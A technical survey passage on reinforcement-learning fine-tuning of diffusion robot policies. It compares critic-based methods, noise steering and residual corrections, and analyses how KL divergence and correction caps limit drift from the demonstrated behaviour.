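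Diffusion-QL performed well on fixed data from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated tasks. On the three kitchen datasets, it averaged 69.0 points, compared with 53.3 for the best earlier method and 38.4 for behavior cloning with a simpler policy. But the method needs careful tuning. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) reran it in *IDQL*, letting only one setting vary between groups of tasks. Its average on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, fell from 70 to 36. Their own method fell from 79 to 73 under the same rule.

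Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, also send a gradient through the whole chain, but they take it from PPO's objective instead of a critic's slope. They draw all the random numbers for an action in advance and treat them as part of the observation, so the denoising chain becomes a deterministic function. A bell curve around its output gives the probability that PPO uses. PPO learns only from actions the robot has executed, so an unfamiliar action can't gain probability just because a critic overestimates it. The method matched DPPO on the Robomimic manipulation tasks and beat it on simulated locomotion. Like DPPO, however, it relies on fresh attempts, so it gives up much of the efficiency of training on a critic's estimates.

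### Choosing or weighting familiar actions

IDQL keeps unfamiliar actions out of the critic's training. It replaces Q(o′, a′) in the target with V(o′), an estimate of what the better recorded actions would earn from o′. V is learned with a squared error that penalizes estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions worth 0.2 and 0.6. An ordinary squared error would put V at their average, 0.4. If errors on the low side count nine times as much, V settles at 0.56, close to the better action's value. V can never exceed the highest estimate among the recorded actions.

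The policy learns by plain behavior cloning. To act, it generates N candidates, and the robot executes the one with the highest critic estimate. This choice brings back the bias of picking a maximum, but it also limits the damage, because choosing among N samples can make any type of action at most N times as frequent as it was under the base policy. If the drawer robot's base policy wedges a finger into the gap in one chunk out of a thousand, choosing the best of ten can raise that to at most about one in a hundred, however wrong the critic is.

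That limit protects less against a flawed critic the more often the behavior-cloned base policy generates strange actions. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a diffusion policy built on a simple network produced many outliers on toy data, and they warn that a critic may give them falsely high values. With this network, drawing more candidates lowered scores, especially in AntMaze. With a better-regularized network that produced fewer outliers, drawing more candidates improved locomotion scores and had little effect in AntMaze.

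Weighted regression is more conservative still. It is behavior cloning with a weight on each recorded action, usually exp(β · A), where A is the action's advantage and β is a setting. With β at 10, an action with an advantage of 0.3 counts about 20 times as much as an average one, and an action with an advantage of −0.1 counts about a third as much. The critic only scores actions that a person or robot took, so an overestimate can make the policy choose a bad recorded action too often but cannot introduce a new one.

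This seems to work poorly for diffusion policies. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that adding the weights to the diffusion loss didn't help. They point to earlier findings that a very flexible network can learn to reproduce all its training examples, whatever their weights. Ren and colleagues built two such methods to compare with DPPO. The one that weighted actions by reward did surprisingly well on the three easier Robomimic tasks but fell behind on the two-armed Transport task.

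### Imitating improved actions

Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, want a policy that can move further from its data than weighted regression allows, but without sending gradients through the denoising chain. Their method improves the actions first and trains the policy afterward. For each recorded observation, it

1. samples several actions from the current policy and keeps those with the highest critic estimates,
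2. moves each of these actions a few small steps in the direction that raises its estimate, and
3. trains the policy to imitate the results with the ordinary behavior-cloning loss.

The first step resembles IDQL. The second makes new actions possible, including ones whose value the critic overestimates. The algorithm keeps a small change to an action only if it raises the critic's estimate, which prevents overshooting but doesn't detect errors in the estimate itself. Each round starts from a policy that has already imitated the previous round's improved actions, so small departures from the demonstrations can accumulate.

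Mark and colleagues use two safeguards. They start the search from actions the policy generates, whereas methods that search the whole action space for the critic's maximum are prone to choosing out-of-distribution actions. They also mostly use a critic called Cal-QL, whose training raises the estimates for recorded actions and lowers those for actions the policy generates when the estimates exceed the value of a reference policy.

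The newest method of this type, *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026), chooses whole plans instead of single actions. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the situations and rewards a sequence of actions will lead to. A planner draws candidate sequences, some from the diffusion policy and some at random, and runs each one through the world model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimated value for the final state. The planner then shifts its search toward the best sequences and repeats the process a few times. The robot executes the beginning of the resulting plan and plans again. Meanwhile, the diffusion policy learns from these attempts by behavior cloning.

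MODIP learns its value estimate from recorded states and rewards, without sampling a next action a′ from the policy, which removes one source of overestimation. However, the planner still searches for the highest score, and it can now exploit errors in the world model as well as in the value estimate. The random candidates also make unfamiliar action sequences easier to find. But the robot executes a plan before the policy imitates it, so if the plan works only in the world model, the failed attempt can be used to correct the model. An additional loss pulls the policy toward the base policy's actions, but its weight declines during training, so it slows early drift but does less to limit where the policy ends up.

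All of MODIP's tests were in simulation, with exact state information instead of camera images. Success on Square rose from 62% to 85%, compared with 81% for policy-agnostic RL. On a kitchen task with incomplete demonstrations, it rose from 32% to 98%. Part of that gain came from the planner, since the fine-tuned diffusion policy reached only 74% without it. When El Asri and colleagues scored the ends of plans with a critic that needs an action from the policy, success on the kitchen task dropped to 60%. The drop is consistent with unfamiliar actions inflating the scores, but they made the change mainly to save computing time and did not isolate the cause.

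### Simulated comparisons

Mark and colleagues used several methods to train policies on recordings, then let each policy practice in simulation. The table gives scores before and after practice. CALVIN is a tabletop benchmark in which a robot must complete four tasks in a row using camera images.

| Simulated task | Diffusion-QL | IDQL | Policy-agnostic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN | 19 → 22 | 19 → 35 | 28 → 61 |
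| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 70 → 44 | 65 → 72 | 59 → 90 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 56 → 57 | 60 → 70 | 67 → 77 |
| Kitchen, partial | 56 → 46 | 70 → 90 | 78 → 94 |
| AntMaze, large, diverse | 22 → 38 | 66 → 69 | 73 → 95 |
| AntMaze, large, play | 60 → 18 | 53 → 41 | 87 → 98 |
| AntMaze, medium, diverse | 14 → 70 | 83 → 86 | 88 → 98 |
| AntMaze, medium, play | 25 → 78 | 81 → 77 | 88 → 98 |

Diffusion-QL's erratic results are consistent with its exposure to the critic's errors. After practice, its score fell by 42 points on one maze and rose by more than 50 on two others. IDQL's scores changed less in either direction, as expected of a method that can only choose among samples. Policy-agnostic RL improved on every task, but it also used a different critic, so the comparison doesn't show that imitating improved actions was the reason. Mark and colleagues also combined the Cal-QL critic with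 an ordinary Gaussian policy, whose scores after practice totaled 629 across the eight tasks, compared with 373 for Diffusion-QL, 540 for IDQL and 711 for policy-agnostic RL. How the critic learns may therefore matter at least as much as how its signal reaches the policy.

Other groups had even less success with Diffusion-QL. Yang and colleagues found it unstable in all their robot control tasks. El Asri and colleagues report that its success rate ended at 0% on Can and Square, where behavior cloning alone reached 87% and 62%. These groups were comparing Diffusion-QL with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Still, a method that can ruin a good base policy when badly tuned is a poor choice for a physical robot.

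### The drop at the start of fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues compared DPPO with six other ways of fine-tuning diffusion policies, most of them based on critics. On simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained with the other methods tended to get worse when fine-tuning began. Ren and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the critics' estimates of the value of the base policy's actions were wrong. The policy learns from these errors until new attempts correct them. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require comparing the critics' estimates with the returns the policy later received.

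The methods that send a critic's gradient into the policy did worst on the Robomimic tasks. Ren and colleagues suspect that an imperfect critic does more harm on these tasks because the reward comes only at the end, which leaves the critic little to learn from, and because the policy produces long action chunks. A chunk of eight commands with seven numbers each has 56 dimensions, and the critic's gradient can be wrong in any of them.

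Mark and colleagues saw a similar drop on a physical robot, a small six-joint arm with one camera. They trained the policy and the critic on ten demonstrations of placing a cup on a drying rack. As a precaution, they had the robot make 20 attempts before updating the policy. Performance still dropped during the first 50 attempts of fine-tuning, although success eventually rose from 55% to 90%. Fine-tuning lasted at most about 70 attempts, so the robot may have spent much of its training performing worse than when it started. The team had seen the same pattern in CALVIN.

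The final result was still good. A simpler method, in which the policy repeatedly imitates its own successful attempts, stayed at 50% on the cup task. On a second task, moving a toy pot into a sink among distracting objects absent from the 20 demonstrations, training raised success from 80% to 100%. The two tasks took 40 to 110 minutes of practice. These trials show that a critic can quickly improve a diffusion policy on real hardware. But Mark and colleagues measured only success, so the results don't show whether the drop came from unfamiliar actions or from poor choices among familiar ones.

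### A penalty along the denoising path

Most of the safeguards so far limit which actions the critic can promote, or make its estimates more cautious. Another approach is to penalize the policy for drifting. In *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy. The reference is a diffusion policy trained on the recordings by behavior cloning.

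Since the probabilities of final actions are unavailable, the method, BDPO, adds up the divergence at each denoising step. The two policies' bell curves for a step have the same spread, so the penalty for that step is

‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₖ²)

where μ and μ_ref are the means that the trained policy and the reference policy produce from the same partly denoised action. If the means differ by 0.02 in one command and σₖ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 nats. If σₖ is 0.01, the same difference costs 2 nats. Late denoising steps usually have little noise, so changes there are expensive. As with DPPO, σₖ has to be above zero.

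The sum over all steps is the divergence between two whole denoising paths, and it relates to the quantity of interest as follows:

KL(paths) = KL(final actions) + average KL(paths leading to the same final action)

The last term can't be negative, so the penalty never understates the drift in the final actions. It can overstate the drift, because two policies might produce the same actions by different paths. But Gao and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes reward minus the path penalty also maximizes reward minus the KL divergence of final actions, and that the last term is zero for that policy. The proof assumes that the learned denoising steps match the ideal ones, but a real network with few steps only approximates them.

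For a given critic, the optimal policy has a simple form:

π(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · exp( Q(o, a) / η )

Here η is the strength of the penalty. Suppose η is 0.1 and two actions are equally likely under the reference policy. If the critic overestimates one of them by 0.3, that action becomes 20 times as likely as the other. If the overestimated action instead starts out a thousand times less likely, the critic would have to overestimate it by 0.69 to make the two equally likely. The penalty therefore protects strongly against actions the demonstrations make very unlikely, but much less against errors in how the critic ranks familiar actions. It also holds back useful new behavior as firmly as harmful behavior, a problem the selective penalty of Sun and Song is meant to avoid.

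BDPO also makes the critic's estimates more conservative. It trains ten critics and sets their targets at the average estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Estimates usually vary more across critics for unfamiliar actions, so those actions get lower values. Gao and colleagues found that subtracting too little led to overestimation and subtracting too much to underestimation. They also train a second set of networks to estimate the value of partly denoised actions, so that each denoising step can learn separately without sending gradients through the whole chain.

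On D4RL, where a score of 100 roughly represents an expert, BDPO averaged 94.7 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with 87.9 for Diffusion-QL and 82.1 for IDQL. On six AntMaze datasets, BDPO averaged 83.7, compared with 69.6 for Diffusion-QL and 79.1 for IDQL. Gao and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and tuned the strength of BDPO's penalty for different tasks. On one of the walking tasks, a penalty that was too weak lowered the score.

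These benchmarks test whether a penalty helps a policy earn more reward from fixed data. They provide little evidence about drift from human behavior, because partly trained software agents generated much of the locomotion data, and the scores measure reward, not distance from the recordings. Gao and colleagues did not test BDPO on a physical robot. In their evaluations, the policy generated ten candidate actions at every step and executed the one with the highest critic estimate. The penalty doesn't cover this selection, so the scored behavior could differ more from the recordings than the penalty indicates.

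## Keeping the base policy fixed: choosing its noise or correcting its output

A penalty can slow a policy's drift, but the network's weights still change. Another option is to keep the base policy fixed and train a small second network. In noise steering, that network chooses the starting noise that the base policy turns into an action. In a residual policy, it adds a correction to the finished action. Both approaches suit large models because training the small network takes far less memory and doesn't require access to the large one's weights. Researchers also present the fixed base policy as a safeguard against drift. It provides some protection, but the robot's behavior can still change a great deal.

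### Reinforcement learning over the noise

With deterministic sampling, a diffusion or flow policy is a fixed function of the observation and the starting noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore treat the policy as part of the robot. In their method, Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a small noise policy receives the observation o and outputs a noise vector w. The base policy turns w into an action a, which the robot executes. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn which w earns the most reward. Training only has to run the base policy forward, without sending gradients through the denoising steps. DSRL could even work on a proprietary model if the owner let customers submit noise and receive actions.

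The simplest version of DSRL applies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored attempts, directly to the noise. This wastes information, because many noise vectors can lead to nearly the same action, especially if the demonstrators all behaved alike. A critic that receives only the noise has to learn the value of each vector separately. Wagenmaker and colleagues call this overlap noise aliasing, and they take advantage of it by training two critics. One estimates the value of an action, and the other estimates the value of a noise vector. The robot first makes some attempts with ordinary Gaussian noise. Training then repeats these steps:

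1. Update the action critic Q(o, a) on stored transitions in the usual way. The next action in its target is the one that the base policy generates from the noise policy's choice.
2. Draw Gaussian noise for stored observations, run the base policy to find the resulting actions, and train the noise critic to match the action critic's estimates for them.
3. Adjust the noise policy to choose noise with a higher estimate from the noise critic.
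4. Choose noise for the current observation, execute the resulting action, and store what happened.

Step 2 can assign a value to noise the robot has never tried if the noise leads to an action similar to one the robot has tried. The stored data don't need to include the noise, so the method can also learn from recordings alone by skipping step 4. On Square, the version with two critics needed about half as much practice as the simple one.

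On simulated locomotion and Robomimic tasks, DSRL came close to the best possible performance with at least five to ten times less practice than the five methods Wagenmaker and colleagues compared it with, which included DPPO, IDQL and Diffusion-QL. They also used it to steer π₀ on a simulated LIBERO task absent from the model's fine-tuning data, and success rose from about 20% to almost 100% after roughly 10,000 steps of practice. The noise for each π₀ chunk has 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 commands. To make learning easier, the noise policy chose only 32 numbers and repeated them for every command. DSRL also improved policies on physical robots, in one case within 50 attempts.

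The offline results are more mixed. Wagenmaker and colleagues used ten tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated locomotion and manipulation problems with fixed recordings. Their base policies succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on each task. DSRL raised success to 93% on a task with one cube and 53% on a task with two, so a base policy that almost never completes a task can still be capable of most of the movements the task requires. Success stayed at 0% on a giant maze and one of the puzzles. DSRL had the best score on about half of the tasks, though it used ten critics and the other methods used two.

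### Does every noise vector give a familiar action?

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that DSRL needs no penalty for unfamiliar actions when it learns offline from the same recordings as the base policy. They reason that a diffusion policy trained in the standard way outputs only in-distribution actions, whatever noise it receives. But the base policy's training covers only noise that a Gaussian is reasonably likely to produce. Given noise far outside that range, the network may output an action that it would almost never produce from Gaussian noise.

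They account for this problem in practice by restricting every number in w to between −b and b. They report that b between 1 and 3 generally worked well for online training, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for offline training. The in-distribution claim is therefore more plausible for DSRL with this restriction than for noise in general.

Even so, the restriction applies to each number separately, so the combination can still be very unusual. On the Can task, w has 28 numbers and b was 1.5. A single Gaussian number falls outside ±1.5 13% of the time, so a value of 1.5 is not unusual. But if the noise policy pushes all 28 numbers to the limit, the length of w is 7.9, compared with about 5.3 for a typical Gaussian draw. Only about 2 in 10,000 draws are that long. With b at 3, the length could reach 15.9, which random sampling would practically never produce.

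The noise critic makes this more of a concern. Step 2 trains it on Gaussian draws, very few of which fall near the corners of the permitted range. Step 3 then searches that range for the highest estimate, so it can select unfamiliar noise whose value the critic overestimates. Critics of actions have the same problem with unfamiliar actions. But unusual noise isn't always harmful. A vector of zeros is also far from a typical draw, and Pan and colleagues' policy performed almost as well with it as with random noise.

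In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) ran DSRL on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit of 100 on the size of the noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues had used a b of 1.5 for the same robot. With the looser limit, the noise grew during training and performance deteriorated. This is good evidence against leaving the noise unbounded, but it is weak evidence of how DSRL performs with its recommended settings.

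A noise policy can also change behavior a lot while choosing only ordinary noise. IDQL, which picks the best of N samples, can make the drawer robot's one-in-a-thousand wedging at most N times as common. A noise policy has no such limit, because it can learn which ordinary noise leads to wedging and choose it every time. Opening the wrong drawer is even easier to amplify, because the base policy already does it often.

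The in-distribution claim also holds only for observations similar to those in the demonstrations. If a series of chosen actions takes the robot into a state the demonstrations never covered, there are no demonstrated actions for that state that the next action could match.

### Staying near the original noise

Simsir and Oguz's own method, LP-DS, shifts random noise instead of replacing it:

w = z + Δ(o, z)

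Here z is ordinary Gaussian noise, and Δ is the output of a small network that starts out near zero. LP-DS trains two critics much as DSRL does, but it limits the average squared length of the shift:

average ‖Δ‖² ≤ δ

The average runs over stored observations and random noise, and δ is 0.35 in most of their experiments. To enforce the limit, the network maximizes

Q_w(o, w) − α · (‖Δ‖² − δ)

where Q_w is the noise critic. The multiplier α rises when the average shift is above the limit and falls when it is below. Researchers therefore set the amount of change they will allow, and the algorithm finds the strength of the penalty.

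If Δ is the same for every z, it changes only the mean of the Gaussian noise, and the KL divergence from the original noise is ½‖Δ‖². At the usual limit on Δ, that is 0.175 nats. The base policy applies the same fixed function to the original and shifted noise, which cannot increase the divergence, so the action distributions also diverge by at most 0.175 nats. A constant shift of this size could make the wedging robot's one-in-a-thousand behavior at most about six times as common.

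In practice, the guarantee is looser. Δ can depend on z, and then ½‖Δ‖² only approximates the divergence. Simsir and Oguz justify this approximation for shifts that change slowly with z. If the network reached the limit by shrinking the spread of one noise number to 41% of normal, the real divergence would be 0.48 nats, almost three times the estimate. The network could also make occasional large shifts, because the limit applies only to the average. It could leave the noise unchanged for 99% of observations and apply a squared shift of 35 to the other 1%, which might be the moments that decide whether the robot succeeds. A shift that large could make the rare wedging action happen almost every time.

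LP-DS still outperformed DSRL and the other methods on most of Simsir and Oguz's benchmarks. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, its return was about 5,000, compared with roughly 4,000 for the next best method. Simsir and Oguz also trained LP-DS in simulation for two tasks on a physical arm. The arm placed a cube correctly in 33 of 40 trials, up from 18 with the base policy, and hung a mug in 17 of 20, up from 11.

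Whether LP-DS preserves the variety of the original behavior depends on δ. On a toy problem with four equally good goals, the policy kept visiting several of them when δ was 0.01 or 0.05, but settled on one when δ was 0.1. DSRL settled on one immediately. In an obstacle course with several usable routes, the policy used only a narrow set of paths when δ was 0.3. On the main benchmarks, values above 0.1 generally gave the best performance. These values of δ aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of noise dimensions, but the results suggest that the settings that give the highest reward may also reduce variety.

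Simsir and Oguz also measured how varied the actions were as a simulated hand learned to manipulate a pen. LP-DS kept more variety than DSRL. DPPO was the only one of the three that changed the base policy's weights, yet it stayed closest to the base policy, so keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee that the behavior is preserved.

### One noise vector for every situation

Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, search for a single noise vector to use for every chunk of every attempt, instead of using a noise policy. In the simplest version, they draw many Gaussian vectors, run several attempts with each, and keep the vector with the highest average reward, which they call a golden ticket. A refined version draws new candidates around the best ones so far. Neither version uses a critic, but a vector's average reward over a few attempts can still be high by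 chance. Patil and colleagues therefore tested the selected vectors on starting conditions that the search had not used.

The best vector beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. On Can, it raised success from 42.8% to 95.0%, but on Square an extensive search found nothing better than the base policy. The method also worked well on π₀, whose noise has 1,600 numbers. DSRL failed to improve on the base policy when it had to choose all 1,600. Patil and colleagues attribute this to DSRL's critic, which they say covers too little of such a large space and overestimates the value of the rest.

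Surprisingly, on one π₀ task, more than half of 200 randomly drawn noise vectors performed better when reused for every chunk than fresh noise drawn for each chunk. This may be because constant noise makes successive chunks follow the same plan, but Patil and colleagues say that a theoretical account is still missing.

These experiments also show how much a fixed network's behavior can depend on its starting noise. On a physical arm, the base policy picked up a cube in 80% of trials. A search over six noise vectors found one that succeeded 98% of the time and another that succeeded in 2 of 50 trials. With a faulty reward that favored missing the cube, the same search would have selected the second vector.

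In a simulated obstacle course, Patil and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations of two routes and then ran it with 300 fixed noise vectors. With some vectors, the policy took other routes, and a few of these succeeded even though nothing in the demonstrations supported them. Steering therefore keeps a robot within what the base policy can do, which may include behavior nobody demonstrated.

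A fixed vector also makes the robot respond to the same observation with the same action chunk every time. If the robot gets stuck and its camera image stops changing, it will repeat the movement that failed. With fresh noise, it might eventually try something else.

### A shared estimate for noise and actions

In DSRL, the noise critic approximates the action critic and adds errors of its own. To avoid these errors, *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network φ(o, a) to summarize an observation and an action as a list of features that help predict what happens next. If the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in these features, the value of an action is a weighted sum of them, ζ · φ(o, a).

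Let f(o, w) be the action that the base policy generates from noise w. The features of the noise are then simply the features of that action, ψ(o, w) = φ(o, f(o, w)), which gives

Q_w(o, w) = ζ · ψ(o, w) = ζ · φ(o, f(o, w)) = Q(o, f(o, w))

The same weights ζ therefore give the value of both the noise and the action, so no second critic is needed. In LARBRID, the full version of the method, a separate network learns ψ by imitating φ, so some mismatch can remain. The approach still seems to help. When Liang and colleagues restored a separate noise critic, learning on HalfCheetah was slower and final performance was lower. LARBRID did about 70% better than DSRL on the two-armed Transport task, and it improved π₀ faster on three simulated tasks.

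LARBRID makes the search for rewarding noise more efficient but doesn't keep the robot any closer to its original behavior. Its objective favors varied noise and doesn't penalize noise that is unlikely under the original Gaussian. Liang and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed for fine-tuning is close to the theoretical minimum, but they assume that the features are known and that some choice of noise can reproduce an optimal policy.

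### Behavior the base policy doesn't have

That last assumption fails when the base policy lacks a behavior the task requires. Suppose every demonstration approaches the drawer from the front, but the robot now has to reach around a box. A noise policy cannot learn to do this if no noise vector makes the base policy reach around the box. Narrow demonstrations make this more likely, because almost every noise vector then leads to nearly the same action. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that many base policies have this problem. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge it and say their method offers no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve.

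When training fails, it is hard to tell whether the base policy lacked the needed behavior or the algorithm failed to find it. Liang and colleagues trained LARBRID on five OGBench tasks where the base policy's success rate was 0%. It reached 99% or 100% on three of them but stayed at 0% on a humanoid maze and on a task where a four-legged robot plays soccer. A variant that trains an action policy instead of choosing noise reached 100% and 99% on those two, which suggests that the base policy lacked the behavior. Liang and colleagues name its poor coverage as one likely cause of the failure in the maze. But Wagenmaker and colleagues had steered base policies trained on the same data, with essentially the same recipe, to 34% and 28% success on these tasks. The base policies therefore probably contained some useful behavior, and at least part of the failure came from the learning process.

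### Correcting the output

Sometimes the missing behavior is tiny. A robot may bring a peg to within a millimeter of a hole and always miss, whatever noise it starts from. A residual policy can fix this by changing the action directly:

executed action = base action + correction

*From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to assembly with a method called ResiP. The base policy plans a chunk of commands, and the robot executes eight of them. For each command, ten times a second on most tasks, a small network computes a correction from the current state and the planned action, so the robot can react in the middle of a chunk. The network outputs a normal distribution over corrections, so PPO can train it directly.

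The table gives success rates in percent for several simulated tasks. Each base policy learned from 50 demonstrations. IDQL is a useful comparison because it can only choose among actions the base policy generates, apart from a little added noise.

| Simulated task | Base policy | IDQL | ResiP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table leg, parts within 1.5 cm of usual position | 54 | 57 | 98 |
| Table leg, parts within 5 cm | 26 | 27 | 76 |
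| Round table, parts within 1.5 cm | 12 | 18 | 94 |
| Round table, parts within 5 cm | 4 | 3 | 77 |
| Lamp, parts within 1.5 cm | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| Lamp, parts within 5 cm | 2 | 1 | 70 |
| Peg in hole, 0.2 mm clearance | 5 | 3 | 99 |

Correcting the base policy's actions helped far more than choosing among them, which made little difference. Ankile and colleagues found that the base policy often pushed a table leg down before lining it up with the hole, and that the residual policy learned to shift the leg sideways first. Reacting at every step also helped. A version that corrected a whole chunk of actions at once learned more slowly and reached 92% on the table leg instead of 98%. When random forces disturbed the parts, ResiP's success rate fell by 12 points, compared with 19 to 26 points for methods that commit to whole chunks.

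The rows with parts up to 5 cm away show the limits of local corrections. If the base policy moves the robot toward the wrong place, a small adjustment may not be enough for the attempt to succeed. Even a successful adjustment can leave the robot in a state from which the base policy can't continue the task.

Small corrections from a residual policy can still produce useful strategies that weren't in the demonstrations. The demonstrators always grasped the foot of the round table from above its center. After training, the robot sometimes grasped the foot from the side when it couldn't reach the center.

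### How large a correction can be

ResiP multiplies the small network's output by 0.1, in units where the workspace runs from −1 to 1. In a workspace 60 cm wide, an output of 1 would move the gripper's target by 3 cm. The scaling favors small corrections but doesn't strictly cap them, because the output is drawn from a bell curve and can exceed 1.

*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) strictly caps the correction that its residual policy adds to the base policy's action. It trains the residual policy with SAC instead of PPO. A squashing function keeps each number in the network's output between −1 and 1, and the method multiplies the output by α, so each number in the correction stays between −α and α. At first, the robot adds the correction at only a small fraction of steps, and that fraction rises steadily to 100%. Without this gradual increase, random early corrections could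 spoil nearly every attempt and leave the algorithm with no successes to learn from.

With exact object positions as input, Policy Decorator brought success close to 100% on all the simulated tasks Yuan and colleagues tried. A residual policy without the cap or the gradual start improved on the diffusion policy in only three of six tasks. Yuan and colleagues usually set α near the typical size of the demonstrated actions, then adjust it slightly. A cap of that size still lets the residual policy cancel a typical action completely or double it.

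Residual policies don't always work better than steering. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried ResiP on two simulated tasks with π₀ and saw no significant improvement, while DSRL improved both. Simsir and Oguz compared shifting the noise with shifting the action on Walker2D, and shifting the action leveled off at a much lower return. Both groups were testing an alternative to their own method, and neither used a task as precise as Ankile and colleagues' peg insertion. Still, the results fit a pattern in which steering works well if the base policy sometimes produces the right actions, and a residual policy works well if the base policy's actions are nearly right.

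### How small corrections add up

Yuan and colleagues argue that limiting the corrections keeps the robot's path close to the original one, and they point to videos in which the motion stays smooth. But the cap limits only how much each action changes, so the robot can still move smoothly to somewhere new.

Suppose each command tells the gripper how far to move, and the residual policy can add at most 2 mm per step. It adds 2 mm to the left at each of 50 steps, and the base policy gives the same commands it would have given anyway. The total displacement is

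50 × 2 mm = 100 mm

At ten steps per second, the gripper is 10 cm off course after five seconds even though every correction was within the cap, and that could be enough to reach the wrong object.

A base policy that reacts to the error can reduce it. If the base policy reverses a tenth of the existing displacement at each step, the error levels off at 20 mm, where the base policy moves the gripper back 2 mm for every 2 mm the residual policy adds. But the base policy learned how to react from demonstrations, and if these never show the gripper that far to the left, the policy may not move it back at all.

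How far the gripper drifts also depends on whether commands specify positions or movements. ResiP's commands specify positions in the workspace, so if the planned positions stay the same, adding 2 mm to each one leaves the gripper only 2 mm off course after 50 steps. However, ResiP's base policy uses its latest observations to make a new plan every eight steps. If each plan starts from the gripper's shifted position and preserves the shift, the error grows by 2 mm per plan and reaches 14 mm by the seventh.

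Contact with objects can magnify the effect of even a single correction. A shift of 2 mm may determine whether the gripper catches a cup's handle or knocks the cup over, leaving the base policy in a scene that the demonstrations may not include. Limits on noise have the same weakness, because they also apply to each action separately. LP-DS's usual limit corresponds to about 0.175 nats per chunk, which allows a total divergence of 17.5 nats over an attempt of 100 chunks. Keeping the gripper within a given region therefore requires a separate limit on its position, which the robot's low-level controller could enforce regardless of what the learned policies output.

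## Measuring drift and holding the policy near the demonstrations

The standard measure of drift is KL divergence. It is easy to compute for the denoising steps of a diffusion policy, but the result depends heavily on how much noise the sampler adds. Methods that limit drift penalize this divergence or use a simpler substitute. Some compare the policy with the base policy, and others compare it with recorded demonstrations.

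### The divergence between two denoising chains

Suppose the base policy and the fine-tuned policy receive the same observation and add the same amount of noise, σₖ, at each denoising step k. Their KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under the fine-tuned policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over outcomes sampled from the fine-tuned policy.

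If an outcome is a whole path from starting noise to finished chunk, its probability is a product with one factor per step, so the logarithm is a sum. The starting noise drops out because both policies draw it from the same Gaussian. Each denoising step contributes

(‖aₖ₋₁ − μ_ref‖² − ‖aₖ₋₁ − μ‖²) / (2σₖ²)

where μ and μ_ref are the means that the fine-tuned and base networks compute from the same partly denoised chunk, aₖ. The fine-tuned policy draws aₖ₋₁ = μ + σₖz, with z fresh Gaussian noise. After this substitution, σₖ²‖z‖² appears in both squares and cancels. The remaining term that contains z averages to zero. This leaves

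KL(paths) = average of Σₖ ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₖ²)

BDPO subtracts a multiple of this sum from the reward. Measuring the sum takes little extra work. The researcher runs the fine-tuned policy, saves every partly denoised chunk, passes each one through the frozen base network and adds up the squared differences.

The formula holds only when both policies use the same amount of noise. If fine-tuning also changes the noise's standard deviation, as it can when a method such as ReinFlow learns how much noise to add, the divergence has additional terms. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.32 nats for each number in the chunk, even if the mean doesn't change. For a chunk of 56 numbers, this adds about 18 nats in a single denoising step.

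As with BDPO's penalty, the sum is an upper bound on the divergence between finished actions, because different paths can end in the same chunk. The gap can be large. Suppose fine-tuning moves one number by 0.05 at one step and moves it back by the same amount at the next, with σ = 0.05 at both steps. Each step contributes 0.5 nats, so the sum is 1 nat, even though the distribution of finished actions hasn't changed.

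The bound is useless with deterministic sampling because the formula divides by σₖ², so any difference between the means makes the divergence infinite as the noise shrinks to zero. The two policies' distributions of finished actions may still be very similar, because the random starting noise spreads the actions out. If that spread has a standard deviation of 0.1 and fine-tuning shifts one number in every finished action by 0.02, the divergence between the distributions is only 0.02 nats. Researchers who use deterministic samplers therefore often measure the squared distance between the actions that two policies produce from the same starting noise. This distance is always finite, but it doesn't directly limit how much more probable an event can become.

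### What a number of nats allows

The divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences of its chunks, averaged over the attempts that the fine-tuned policy makes. This is because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the world's responses to them. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel when the two policies are compared. At 0.024 nats per chunk, an attempt of 100 chunks reaches 2.4 nats.

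That total limits how much more common any event can become. If an event has probability p under the base policy and q after fine-tuning, then

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ total KL

Suppose the base policy knocks over a cup in 1% of attempts. If the fine-tuned policy diverges from it by 2.4 nats, that rate can rise to at most 66%. At 0.6 nats, it can rise to at most 25%. These are worst cases, and a policy can drift by many nats without ever touching the cup.

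The same physical change can produce either number. If σ is 0.05 at every step, 2.4 nats corresponds to a summed squared shift of

2.4 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.012

At a σ of 0.1, the same shift gives a KL divergence of 0.012 / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.6 nats. At a σ of 0.0001, roughly where an ordinary noise schedule ends, the divergence is 600,000 nats. A KL limit therefore can't be interpreted without its noise level, and a researcher could meet almost any limit by adding noise.

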